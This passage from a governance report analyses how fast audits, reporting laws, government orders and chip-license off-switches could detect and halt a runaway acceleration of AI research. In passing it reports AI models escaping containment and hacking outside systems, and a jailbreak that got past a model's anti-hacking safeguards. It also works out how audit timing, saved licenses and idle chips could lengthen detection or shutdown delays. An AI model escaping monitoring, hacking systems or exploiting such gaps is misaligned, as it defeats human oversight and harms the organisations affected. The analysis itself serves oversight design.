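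Outside reviewers could do much less under the earlier terms, as METR's October review of another part of the August report shows. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. They looked at misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

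The November study of acceleration had better access to the company, but that access was still limited. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. Lorica adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up in messier work is uncertain.

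Employees could also report an acceleration. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Fist and colleagues note that California's law protects staff who report an activity they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger. An employee can report before any deadline, but must first recognize the danger and be willing to risk their career.

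### Reporting deadlines in the law

Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are short compared with the time evaluators take. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice gives exact deadlines.

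| Rule | What a company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
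| EU AI Act | A model that reaches 10^25 training operations | Two weeks |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The incident deadlines would probably not require a company to report an unusual research speed-up if no incident occurred. SB 53's critical safety incidents include events such as a death or injury after a company loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Faster research alone does not meet the definition. Fist and colleagues find that neither state law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. They add that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a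 recent case in which a model used inside the company got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

SB 53's quarterly summary, which goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, comes closest. A company that had assessed research automation as a catastrophic risk would have to include that assessment. But the law ties catastrophic risk to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it leaves the company to judge whether faster research makes such an incident more likely.

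SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, according to Anthropic's disclosure of December 4. Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so a leading model could fall outside the law just as progress is speeding up. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, but its rules focus on models that companies put on the market and are poorly suited to a model kept for internal research.

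Two bills in Congress would narrow the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports on the risks of internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, is more directly relevant because it would cover an internal model that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the text that the Institute for Progress quotes requires the model to have shown this ability "when unprompted". A strict reading might exclude the ordinary case, in which a company deliberately uses its models to do research.

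All these incident deadlines start when the company learns of the event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a model that broke into a real outside system during a test in January 2026. Anthropic found the case only in August, in a set of transcripts that an earlier search had missed. A report filed within 15 days of that discovery would still have come about seven months after the break-in.

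### How long audits take to notice

An audit can detect an acceleration even if the company hasn't recognized or reported it. Auditors would compare test scores with the computing power used to achieve them, check how much of the research is done by AI, and interview staff. Most of the delay in detection comes from the time between scheduled audits.

Suppose audits take place every T days and each has a probability p of noticing an acceleration that is under way. If the acceleration starts at a random point in the cycle, the next audit is T/2 days away on average. Each audit that misses it adds another T days, and the average number of misses is 1/p − 1. So

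mean delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With audits every 90 days that each have an even chance of noticing, the mean delay is 135 days.

| Interval between audits | Mean delay if p = 0.5 | Mean delay if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 548 days | 223 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 55 days |
| 30 days | 45 days | 18 days |
| 7 days | 10.5 days | 4.3 days |
| 1 day | 1.5 days | 0.6 days |

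Some delays are much longer than the mean. With quarterly audits and p = 0.5, one acceleration in eight is missed by three audits in a row and goes undetected for at least 270 days. If software doubles every 30 days, that is enough time for a 512-fold gain.

The formula also overstates the chance of detection by treating each audit as independent. Auditors who miss the acceleration because they lack the right data or look in the wrong place are likely to miss it again. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but left out the set with the January incident, so repeating the same search would not have found the incident. According to the blog post on the August risk report, Anthropic was also slow to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse classifiers.

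Then the auditors have to reach a conclusion and pass it on. Recent assessments give an idea of how long that takes:

| Assessment | Period or date it covers | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four companies | February 16 – March 16, 2026 | May 19 | 64 days |
| Anthropic's own risk report | Up to July 15 | August 14 | 30 days |
| METR's review of its misalignment section | Up to July 15 | October 20 | 97 days |
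| METR's review of its automated research section | Up to July 15 | November 5 | 113 days |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | August 12 – October 29 | November 5 | 7 days |

The four-company study is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that looked at the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. The seven days in the last row are a little misleading because the study itself had taken eleven weeks.

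The fourth row matters most because it concerns the threshold that Anthropic's models may have crossed by July 15. A government that relied on the published review would have learned of this 113 days later. If software was becoming twice as good every 47 to 70 days, as Cotra's calculation implies, it would have become three to five times as good by then. Publication dates partly reflect negotiations over confidential material, and a regulator could require auditors to phone in urgent findings the same day. But an auditor will still hesitate to raise an alarm on a first suspicion, particularly if doing so could stop a company's work.

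### Surprise visits and continuous checks

A developer that knows the schedule can begin a risky project the day after an audit. If audits happen every 90 days and each has a 50% chance of detecting the project, this timing raises the mean delay before detection from 135 days to 180. Unannounced audits prevent developers from timing projects this way and make it harder to hide evidence before the auditors arrive.

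Making audits a surprise, without making them more frequent, shortens the mean delay only if it raises p. With p at 0.5, if auditors come once a quarter on a random day, the mean delay is about 139 days, slightly more than with fixed dates, because two visits can fall further apart. If surprise raised p to 0.8, the mean delay would fall to about 74 days.

Checking more often helps far more than checking more thoroughly. A daily check with a one-in-ten chance of detecting the acceleration finds it after 9.5 days on average, while a perfect quarterly audit takes 45 days. This favors automatic measurements of test scores and computing over a long visit by experts, provided that the daily misses are independent. If a check can't detect the acceleration at all, repeating it won't help.

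Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate goes off wrongly three or four times a year, and somebody has to investigate each alarm before a government can treat it as grounds for a halt. Checks can also flag more material than people could read. After the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude, the company's own AI model, reviewed those. But if the AI that reviews the records comes from the same company as the AI under review, an outside body has reason to want its own tools.

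Much of this monitoring takes place after the event. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists automated offline monitoring of internal use separately from controls that block an action as it happens. The report is mainly about misbehavior by models. An acceleration could come from models that do exactly the research they are asked to do, so monitoring the pace of research requires different data.

### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

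The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with a similar timing problem for decades. It sets its detection goals by how fast each material could become part of a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* gives these figures:

| Material | Time to turn it into bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | About 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as pure compounds | One month |
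| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Inspectors aim to detect missing material sooner when it is more dangerous. But even for the most dangerous materials, their target detection time is longer than a country would need to convert them. The system therefore depends partly on deterrence, since a country that expects to be detected within weeks may decide not to try.

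The same principle would tie the interval between AI audits to the software doubling time. Suppose each audit has a 50% chance of noticing an acceleration, and the aim is to notice it, on average, before software has doubled once. The formula gives an interval of 94 days if software doubles every 141 days, today's average pace. The interval falls to 20 days if software doubles every 30 days, and to less than five if it doubles every seven. Quarterly audits would therefore roughly suit today's pace but be far too infrequent for the two faster ones. These intervals also leave no time to write up a finding or decide what to do about it.

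The comparison fails because inspectors can't measure algorithms the way they measure nuclear material. They can weigh the material, seal it and compare the total with the books. The IAEA's goals refer to definite amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and removing that much leaves a gap in the stock, whereas an algorithm can be copied without anything going missing. A better training method may be a few hundred lines of code, or an idea in a researcher's head, and no inventory would show that it exists. Chips are closer to nuclear material, because inspectors can count them and check where they are, but they don't change during a software-only acceleration.

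Conversion times also stay much the same from year to year, because chemistry and engineering set them, so the IAEA can fix its goals in advance. An AI inspector, by contrast, is trying to find out the software doubling time. If it fell from 141 days to 30, the audit interval would have to shrink with it, but under quarterly audits it could take months for anyone to notice the change.

### Audits under the White House Accord

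The United States has so far agreed on outside auditors but not on how often they should audit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and its four commitments include no dates.

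Under the dates announced on December 3, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The audit interval, T in the formula, has not been set either. If audits were annual, as is usual for company accounts, the average delay at p = 0.5 would be a year and a half.

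The published wording also addresses a different danger. The White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the controls are meant to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover break-ins such as the one Anthropic found in August, but an auditor could check for them thoroughly without examining how fast a company's algorithms were improving.

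## How long governments take to order a halt

After a warning about runaway AI research, chips keep running until someone with authority orders a halt. Officials first have to establish what has happened, and government lawyers have to find a law that covers it. The agencies involved must agree, or a president must overrule the ones that don't. Then someone has to draft an order that companies can follow and deliver it to everyone who must obey. A company can still ask a court to suspend the order.

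No government has yet ordered a halt to AI research, so there is no record of how long it takes to order one. But the US Commerce Department acted on two related problems in 2026. It forced two AI models offline about a day after officials first heard of a weakness in one of them. It also restricted remote access to AI chips, more than three years after it had publicly identified the gap.

### The Fable 5 directive

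Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The model had the same underlying abilities as the company's Mythos models, which Anthropic considered too skilled at hacking for general release, but it had safeguards to block hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards, known as a "jailbreak".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived, to the minute. Most of the other times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

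| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon tells senior officials about the jailbreak |
| June 12, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
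| June 12, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic has taken both models offline for everyone |
| June 26 | The government partly eases the restrictions |
| June 30 | The government lifts them |

Officials apparently first learned of the jailbreak on June 11. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. Axios reports that Amazon called on Thursday night, in which case the government would have gone from warning to order in less than 24 hours. Even if Jassy first called early that morning, it took less than 42 hours. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. If it had, officials may have been suspicious before June 11.

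The government gathered evidence and reached agreement overnight and the next morning. At least five other companies also called officials about the model. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and the 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. The letter came nearly three hours later. (The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from the letter, but Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before it.) Anthropic then complied in less than five hours.

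The department relied on export controls for its legal authority. US rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The directive therefore covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case where export control powers were used this way.

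The government argued that the jailbreak opened up hacking abilities that threatened national security. One official told Axios that other companies' models posed no such threat because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos. Models at that level would have to go through the administration so it could make sure the government's own defenses were strong enough. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem and could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access.

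Anthropic objected that it had seen very little evidence. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was far out of proportion.

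Anthropic did not dispute that governments should have such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for one in an essay two days before the directive (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But the company wanted Congress to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, and no such process existed. Members of Congress later asked what analysis officials had done before imposing the controls, according to The Washington Post. The government acted within a day partly because it did not have to show anyone its evidence first.

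Lifting the restrictions took 18 days. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but the talks ended without a result two days later. On June 26 the government let the company offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He kept the right to reimpose them, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

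### Why a research halt could take longer

The directive concerned access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, it did not cover the company's other models or require the company to stop any research or switch off any chips. American employees could apparently have kept using the two models to develop the next one. Compliance was also easy to check because anyone with an account could see that the models were gone, whereas nobody outside a company can see whether its researchers have stopped work.

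The evidence was also simpler. A security expert can repeat a jailbreak and see what the model does, but an acceleration is a trend, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate one. Waiting for a similar study would take officials far longer than all the events of June 11 and 12.

The government had also done some of its deciding before the launch. Anthropic had told it several times that Fable 5 was coming, and it did not object. But the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, Herrera and Nolan write, citing The Washington Post. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over military use of its models. A government with no such history might want more time before acting against a company worth nearly a trillion dollars.

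Anthropic obeyed the same evening, so the case doesn't show how long a court challenge would delay an order. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". The department had used powers that were not designed for publicly available AI systems, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. If Anthropic had sued, a judge could have suspended the order during the case. An order to stop research at several competing companies would cost them much more, so a lawsuit would be more likely.

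### Three years to restrict remote access to chips

The October 2022 controls on chip sales to China did not clearly cover renting the same chips through the cloud, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains, so Chinese companies could use chips abroad that they could not buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised this concern in a rule of October 17, 2023. A rule addressing it took effect 1,129 days later, on November 19, 2026. If software efficiency doubles every 141 days, it improves more than 250-fold in that time.

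Much of the delay came from disagreement about whether to act at all. When BIS asked for comments, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advised against new controls on American cloud companies. CSET (2024) thought few Chinese developers were renting chips this way and foreign providers would take over the business. It also warned that the United States would lose useful insight into Chinese AI development. Later that month, the Commerce Department proposed new requirements for cloud providers to help detect malicious foreign cyber activity (BIS, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

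Legal authority was another obstacle. Export law deals mainly with goods, software and technology, and BIS regarded cloud computing as a service. The bureau had been trying for 15 years to clarify how export controls apply to the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to give it explicit power over remote access, Crowell & Moring reported. The November rule instead controls the chips, requiring a license if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

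Once the government had decided, the formal steps took days. BIS filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It could take effect that quickly because it was an interim final rule, which applies while the public is still commenting, in this case until January 19, 2027. Agencies had also settled who was in charge. According to the BIS announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

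So the paperwork need not be slow, even for a rule that affects many companies in many countries. Most of the three years went into deciding whether to act and under what power, and a crisis might greatly shorten that. But the rule did not stop any chips from running on the day it took effect. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". That penalty threatens their supply of new chips but leaves their existing chips running.

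### A court test for blocking models

A law passed in advance could remove doubt about legal authority, but it could also add steps to ordering a halt. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block the release or use of a model only by petitioning a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

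The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, as Hashim reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

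There is a good case for involving a judge. The June directive rested on evidence that Anthropic disputed and the public never saw, and a court would have made the government present it. An order that a court has already approved is also less likely to collapse a week later. Hashim, who is critical of the draft, sees it as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government.

But "imminent" is hard to apply to a software-only acceleration. Suppose AI systems at a company double the efficiency of its software every week. Nobody is in danger yet, and the department can't say which future model will cause harm or how. By the time it could prove an imminent catastrophe of one of the listed kinds, the software might have improved many times over. The power to block a model's release or use may also not cover training the next one. Hashim credits the draft with provisions on the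 risks of automated AI research, but these are separate from the test for blocking a model.

The draft would give independent evaluators 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk, which is longer than the whole June response took. In that time, software that doubles in performance every week would become about 35% better. The department would then have to write its petition, and the court would have to hear it. Judges can grant emergency orders within days, but they usually require a clear showing of immediate harm, which the department would not be able to make.

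After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The wording it called "not precise enough" concerned which state laws the bill would override, not the court test.

### Are the tools already there?

People who want governments to be able to slow AI development disagree about how much preparation this would require. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, says "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

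In *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week later, the AI Futures Project says the government could already make US companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". Its simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors with extensive access would check the records. If penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough.

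The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the employees were writing about leading developers worldwide and the AI Futures Project about American ones. The project also calls its pause a stopgap, during which companies could prepare training data for later and human researchers could keep making models cheaper to run. Its better-designed options take more preparation, and some may need approval from Congress. A government agency with the power to force audits on companies might also need a new law.

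The June case supports the AI Futures Project's point that the US government can make a company do something drastic within hours, even without a law written for the purpose. It gives much less support to the idea that officials could confirm a pause in research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt AI development on demand. One of the unanswered research questions it lists is what emergency response plan governments and AI projects should have.

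"Little setup time" also doesn't include the time needed to decide. Staff at the AI Futures Project agree that strong measures should begin once AI can fully automate coding, but disagree about whether to begin now. They warn that by the time everyone accepts that AI has reached that milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. If a small group of specialists who share a model of AI progress can't agree on when to act, several government departments may need a long time to agree.

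### How the default changes the decision

Before June 12, Fable 5 stayed online unless the government acted. After that, it needed government approval to come back online, so the models stayed off the market when the talks stalled. Chip licenses can put the same kind of approval requirement in place before any emergency begins.

Suppose nine authorizers vote on whether a group of chips may keep running. If six must approve each renewal, four refusals leave at most five approvals, and the chips stop when their current licenses run out. If six must approve a shutdown, four refusals leave at most five votes for it, and the chips keep running. With all nine voting, the outcomes are:

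| Authorizers who want a halt | Six must approve each renewal | Six must approve a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Chips keep running | Chips keep running |
| 4 or 5 | Chips stop | Chips keep running |
| 6 or more | Chips stop | Chips stop |

If k of n authorizers must approve something, n − k + 1 can block it. The shutdown and renewal rules give different results only when four or five authorizers want a halt, which is likely early in an acceleration, when the evidence is still disputed. Under the shutdown rule, those four or five have to persuade one or two colleagues while the research continues, whereas under the renewal rule, the people who want the chips to keep running have to do the persuading.

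The two systems can require the same number of votes for a halt. If a renewal needed only four approvals, six refusals would stop the chips, just as six votes would order a shutdown. Even then, an authorizer who is ill, undecided or out of contact would help to stop the chips under the renewal rule but help to keep them running under the shutdown rule, because a missing vote counts as a refusal in both.

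Suppose each authorizer has a one-in-ten chance of being out of reach, independently of the others. If a shutdown needs six votes and exactly six authorizers want one, all six have to respond, so the order fails 47% of the time. Under the original renewal rule, the chips need six approvals to keep running, so they could stop by accident. When all nine authorizers want the chips to run, the chance that four or more are out of reach is about 0.8% per renewal. With weekly renewals, that would cause an accidental stop about once every two years and four months. A public holiday or a cyberattack could make several authorizers unreachable at once and make such stops more common.

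Accidental stops can disrupt hospitals or banks that rely on the same chips. An operator whose chips have stopped twice for no good reason will press for longer licenses or fewer required signatures, and either would slow a genuine halt.

### Votes between the United States and China

Now suppose that the United States and China each appoint four of the nine authorizers, a neutral body appoints the ninth, and the licenses cover chips in both countries. If a shutdown needs six approvals, either country can block it, so the two governments would have to agree in the middle of an emergency, when each might suspect the other of being ahead. If each license renewal needs six approvals instead, either country can stop the chips on its own, and the governments' main agreement has to come earlier, when they set up the system.

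The renewal rule would give each government a powerful way to hurt the other. China could refuse a renewal during a tariff dispute, or the United States could refuse one to damage a Chinese company. If a refusal stops chips in both countries, it also hurts the side that refuses. That should discourage such refusals, but the country with fewer licensed chips has less to lose. Either government might therefore insist on the shutdown rule, even if it believed the renewal rule was safer.

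Another reason the AI Futures Project expects international arrangements to take longer is that two governments have to agree on auditors they both trust, whereas the United States can choose its own. The United States could also start alone. The group estimates that it leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted.

Without preparation, an international pause might also have to be much cruder than a domestic one. Neither government could be sure that the other's data centers were only serving customers and not training models, so each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. That would cut off services that millions of people use, so officials would probably want stronger evidence before ordering it than before pausing training alone.

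## How quickly an expiring license stops a chip

Once authorizers withhold licenses, the delay before the chips stop depends on how much work each license allows and how many unused licenses the owner holds. Nobody has measured this delay. Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still lack working prototypes, so estimates have to be calculated from proposed designs.

### One license from signature to expiry

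In Petrie's firmware design of 2024, the owner loads a signed license onto the chip. Then:

1. When the chip starts up, or when its previous license has run out, it looks in its memory for a new one.
2. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the license is for this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance makes sense (a negative number would not).
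3. If it finds no valid license, it reports an error and does no computing.
4. If the license is valid, the chip permanently records the license number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles per second), a realistic speed for an AI chip, the license would last about 6.8 days. If the owner slowed the chip to 1.2 GHz, the license would last 9.6 days, but the chip would do no more work in total.

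A license could also set a quota of arithmetic operations, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests. A chip running at full capacity would then use up its license sooner than one that spends half its time waiting for data.

In the firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance and needs a fresh license to start again. After renewals stop, a crash or a power cut can therefore end a chip's work early, unless the owner has saved a license.

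### How short can a license be?

A chip has to remember which licenses it has used, or the owner could load the same one forever. Petrie's most secure option is to keep this record in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow once and never reset. Each license uses up one fuse, or one bit of memory. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare, and a chip might stay in service for five years, or 1,826 days. So

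shortest license period = service life ÷ number of spare bits

A chip with 100 spare bits can take one license every 18 days, and a chip with 20 can take one every 91 days. Issuing the 6.8-day licenses in the example would require about 270 bits. Each restart also uses up a license, so a chip with 100 spare bits that restarts every week would run out of spare bits in less than two years, however long its licenses were meant to last.

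Petrie also describes a way around the limit. The chip can generate a random number each time it needs a license, and the regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that number. Old licenses then fail, so the chip doesn't need to keep a record. This makes the system more complicated, and the chip needs a new reply every time it starts up.

A later, more ambitious design uses this as its normal method. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, or "security blocks", into each chip. Each block controls something simple but essential, such as part of the circuitry for addition or for routing data. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's area. Each block sends out its own random number, receives its own license, and switches off the function it controls when its allowance reaches zero. Spreading the controls across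 the chip makes tampering much harder than in the firmware design.

Petrie suggests mixing several types of block on one chip, so that a flaw in one type doesn't defeat the whole system. The types differ in how often they can take a license:

| Design | Permanent memory for licenses | License period |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, few spare bits | 20 bits per chip | 91 days |
| Firmware, more spare bits | 100 bits per chip | 18 days |
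| Security block, main version | None | No limit from memory |
| Security block without a random number generator | About 2,000 bits per block | 1 day |
| Security block without cryptography | 10,000 bits per block | About a month |

In the last type, the block and the authorizer share a long secret. Each license reveals 50 bits of it, so about 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most half. Daily licenses over the same period would need about 91,000 bits, nine times as many as the block has. But if some blocks on a chip need daily licenses and others need monthly ones, the daily ones can stop the chip within a day, because it can't compute correctly when some of its parts are off.

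With the newer design, communication is the practical limit on how short a license can be. Petrie advises making licenses last for days, to allow time to restore a lost connection or to send licenses another way, by satellite or on a storage device carried to the data center.

Shorter licenses also require more signing. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need a billion licenses a day, or nearly 12,000 every second. Only a computer can sign that fast, so in practice officials would approve a policy and software would keep signing until somebody intervened. That would weaken one advantage of licenses, which is that a missing vote counts as a refusal. The authorizers could restore it by making the signing software depend on a fresh approval every few days.

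### How long chips run after renewals stop

Suppose each license lasts P days in normal use, no chip has a spare, and the chips' expiry dates are spread evenly. On the day renewals stop, some chips have almost a full license left and others have almost nothing. After t days,

share of chips still running = 1 − t/P

Half the chips have stopped after P/2 days, and the last one stops after P days, so the mean delay is P/2. Because they stop at an even rate, the chips do as much computing in those P days as the whole group would do in P/2 days. If all the licenses expired on the same date, the mean delay would still be P/2, but the authorities could have to wait the full P days before any chip stopped.

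Owners can lengthen the delay by saving licenses. If each chip has k unused licenses in reserve, it runs for at least kP days after renewals stop, and

longest delay = (1 + k)P

| License period | Mean delay, none saved | Longest delay, none saved | Longest delay, one saved | Longest delay, four saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
| 6.8 days | 3.4 days | 6.8 days | 13.6 days | 34 days |
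| 18 days | 9 days | 18 days | 36 days | 90 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days | 150 days |
| 91 days | 45.5 days | 91 days | 182 days | 455 days |

A chip can use saved licenses to keep running after the regulator stops issuing new ones, and a few saved licenses can matter more than how long each one lasts. A chip with a weekly license and four more in reserve can run for up to five weeks, longer than a chip with a single monthly license. If a regulator issues a year's supply of weekly licenses at once to save paperwork, it may have to wait a year for the last chips to stop.

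Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to issue more licenses only after the chip produces a signed report showing that it has used the earlier ones. But the firmware design records a license as used when the chip starts on it, so an owner could collect the next license on the first day of the current one and have almost two periods' worth of licensed work available. To keep the delay close to one period, the regulator would also have to ask for the meter reading and issue the next license only when the current one had nearly run out.

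The random numbers in the 2025 design make it harder to save license files for later. If a block accepts a license only for its latest number, and loses that number when the power goes off, an old file soon becomes useless. But each valid license adds to the block's allowance, so an owner could load several in a row unless the authorizer limited how many it signed.

These formulas assume that chips stay in normal use, but an owner who knows that renewals have stopped may use them differently. The meter in the 2025 design counts operations rather than time, so an idle chip keeps its allowance as long as it has power. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with an average of 3.5 days of use left on each. It could stop serving customers and run 1,000 chips at a time on research, which could then continue for about 35 days. Adding an expiry date would prevent the company from stretching its allowance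 this way, but the chip would need a clock that the regulator could trust.

### Training runs stall, research agents fade

Large training runs would stop much sooner than the average chip. In such a run, thousands of chips each compute part of every step and then exchange results, so one missing chip can hold up all the others. If a job needs n chips and their expiry dates are spread at random, the first license runs out, on average, after

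P ÷ (n + 1)

If weekly licenses stop being renewed, a job on one chip runs for another 3.5 days on average, a job on an eight-chip server for about 19 hours, and a training run on 10,000 chips for about one minute.

The owner can then restart the run on the chips that remain. If a tenth of the chips were spares, the run could continue at full size, with interruptions, for a tenth of the license period, or about 17 hours, before it had to shrink. An owner who planned ahead could load every license on the same day, so the run would stay at full size until all its chips stopped together. To prevent this, the regulator could make the first license for each chip a different length.

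Newer training methods also depend less on constant contact between chips. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on separate groups of chips that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Groups that work independently for that long should cope better when others drop out.

AI agents doing research are harder to stop quickly. Each needs only a few chips, and one agent can usually keep working when another stops. If an eight-chip server loses a chip, the owner can combine the other seven with working chips from other servers. The number of agents would then fall roughly in proportion to the number of working chips, and half would still be running at P/2.

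Research might slow down even less than that. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, halving the research labor slows progress by only 19% if experiments keep all their computing power. Under that assumption, a fade over seven days would allow as much progress as 5.4 days at full speed. If progress slowed in proportion to the chips lost, the fade would allow 3.5 days' worth. The actual figure is probably in between, because experiments would lose chips too.

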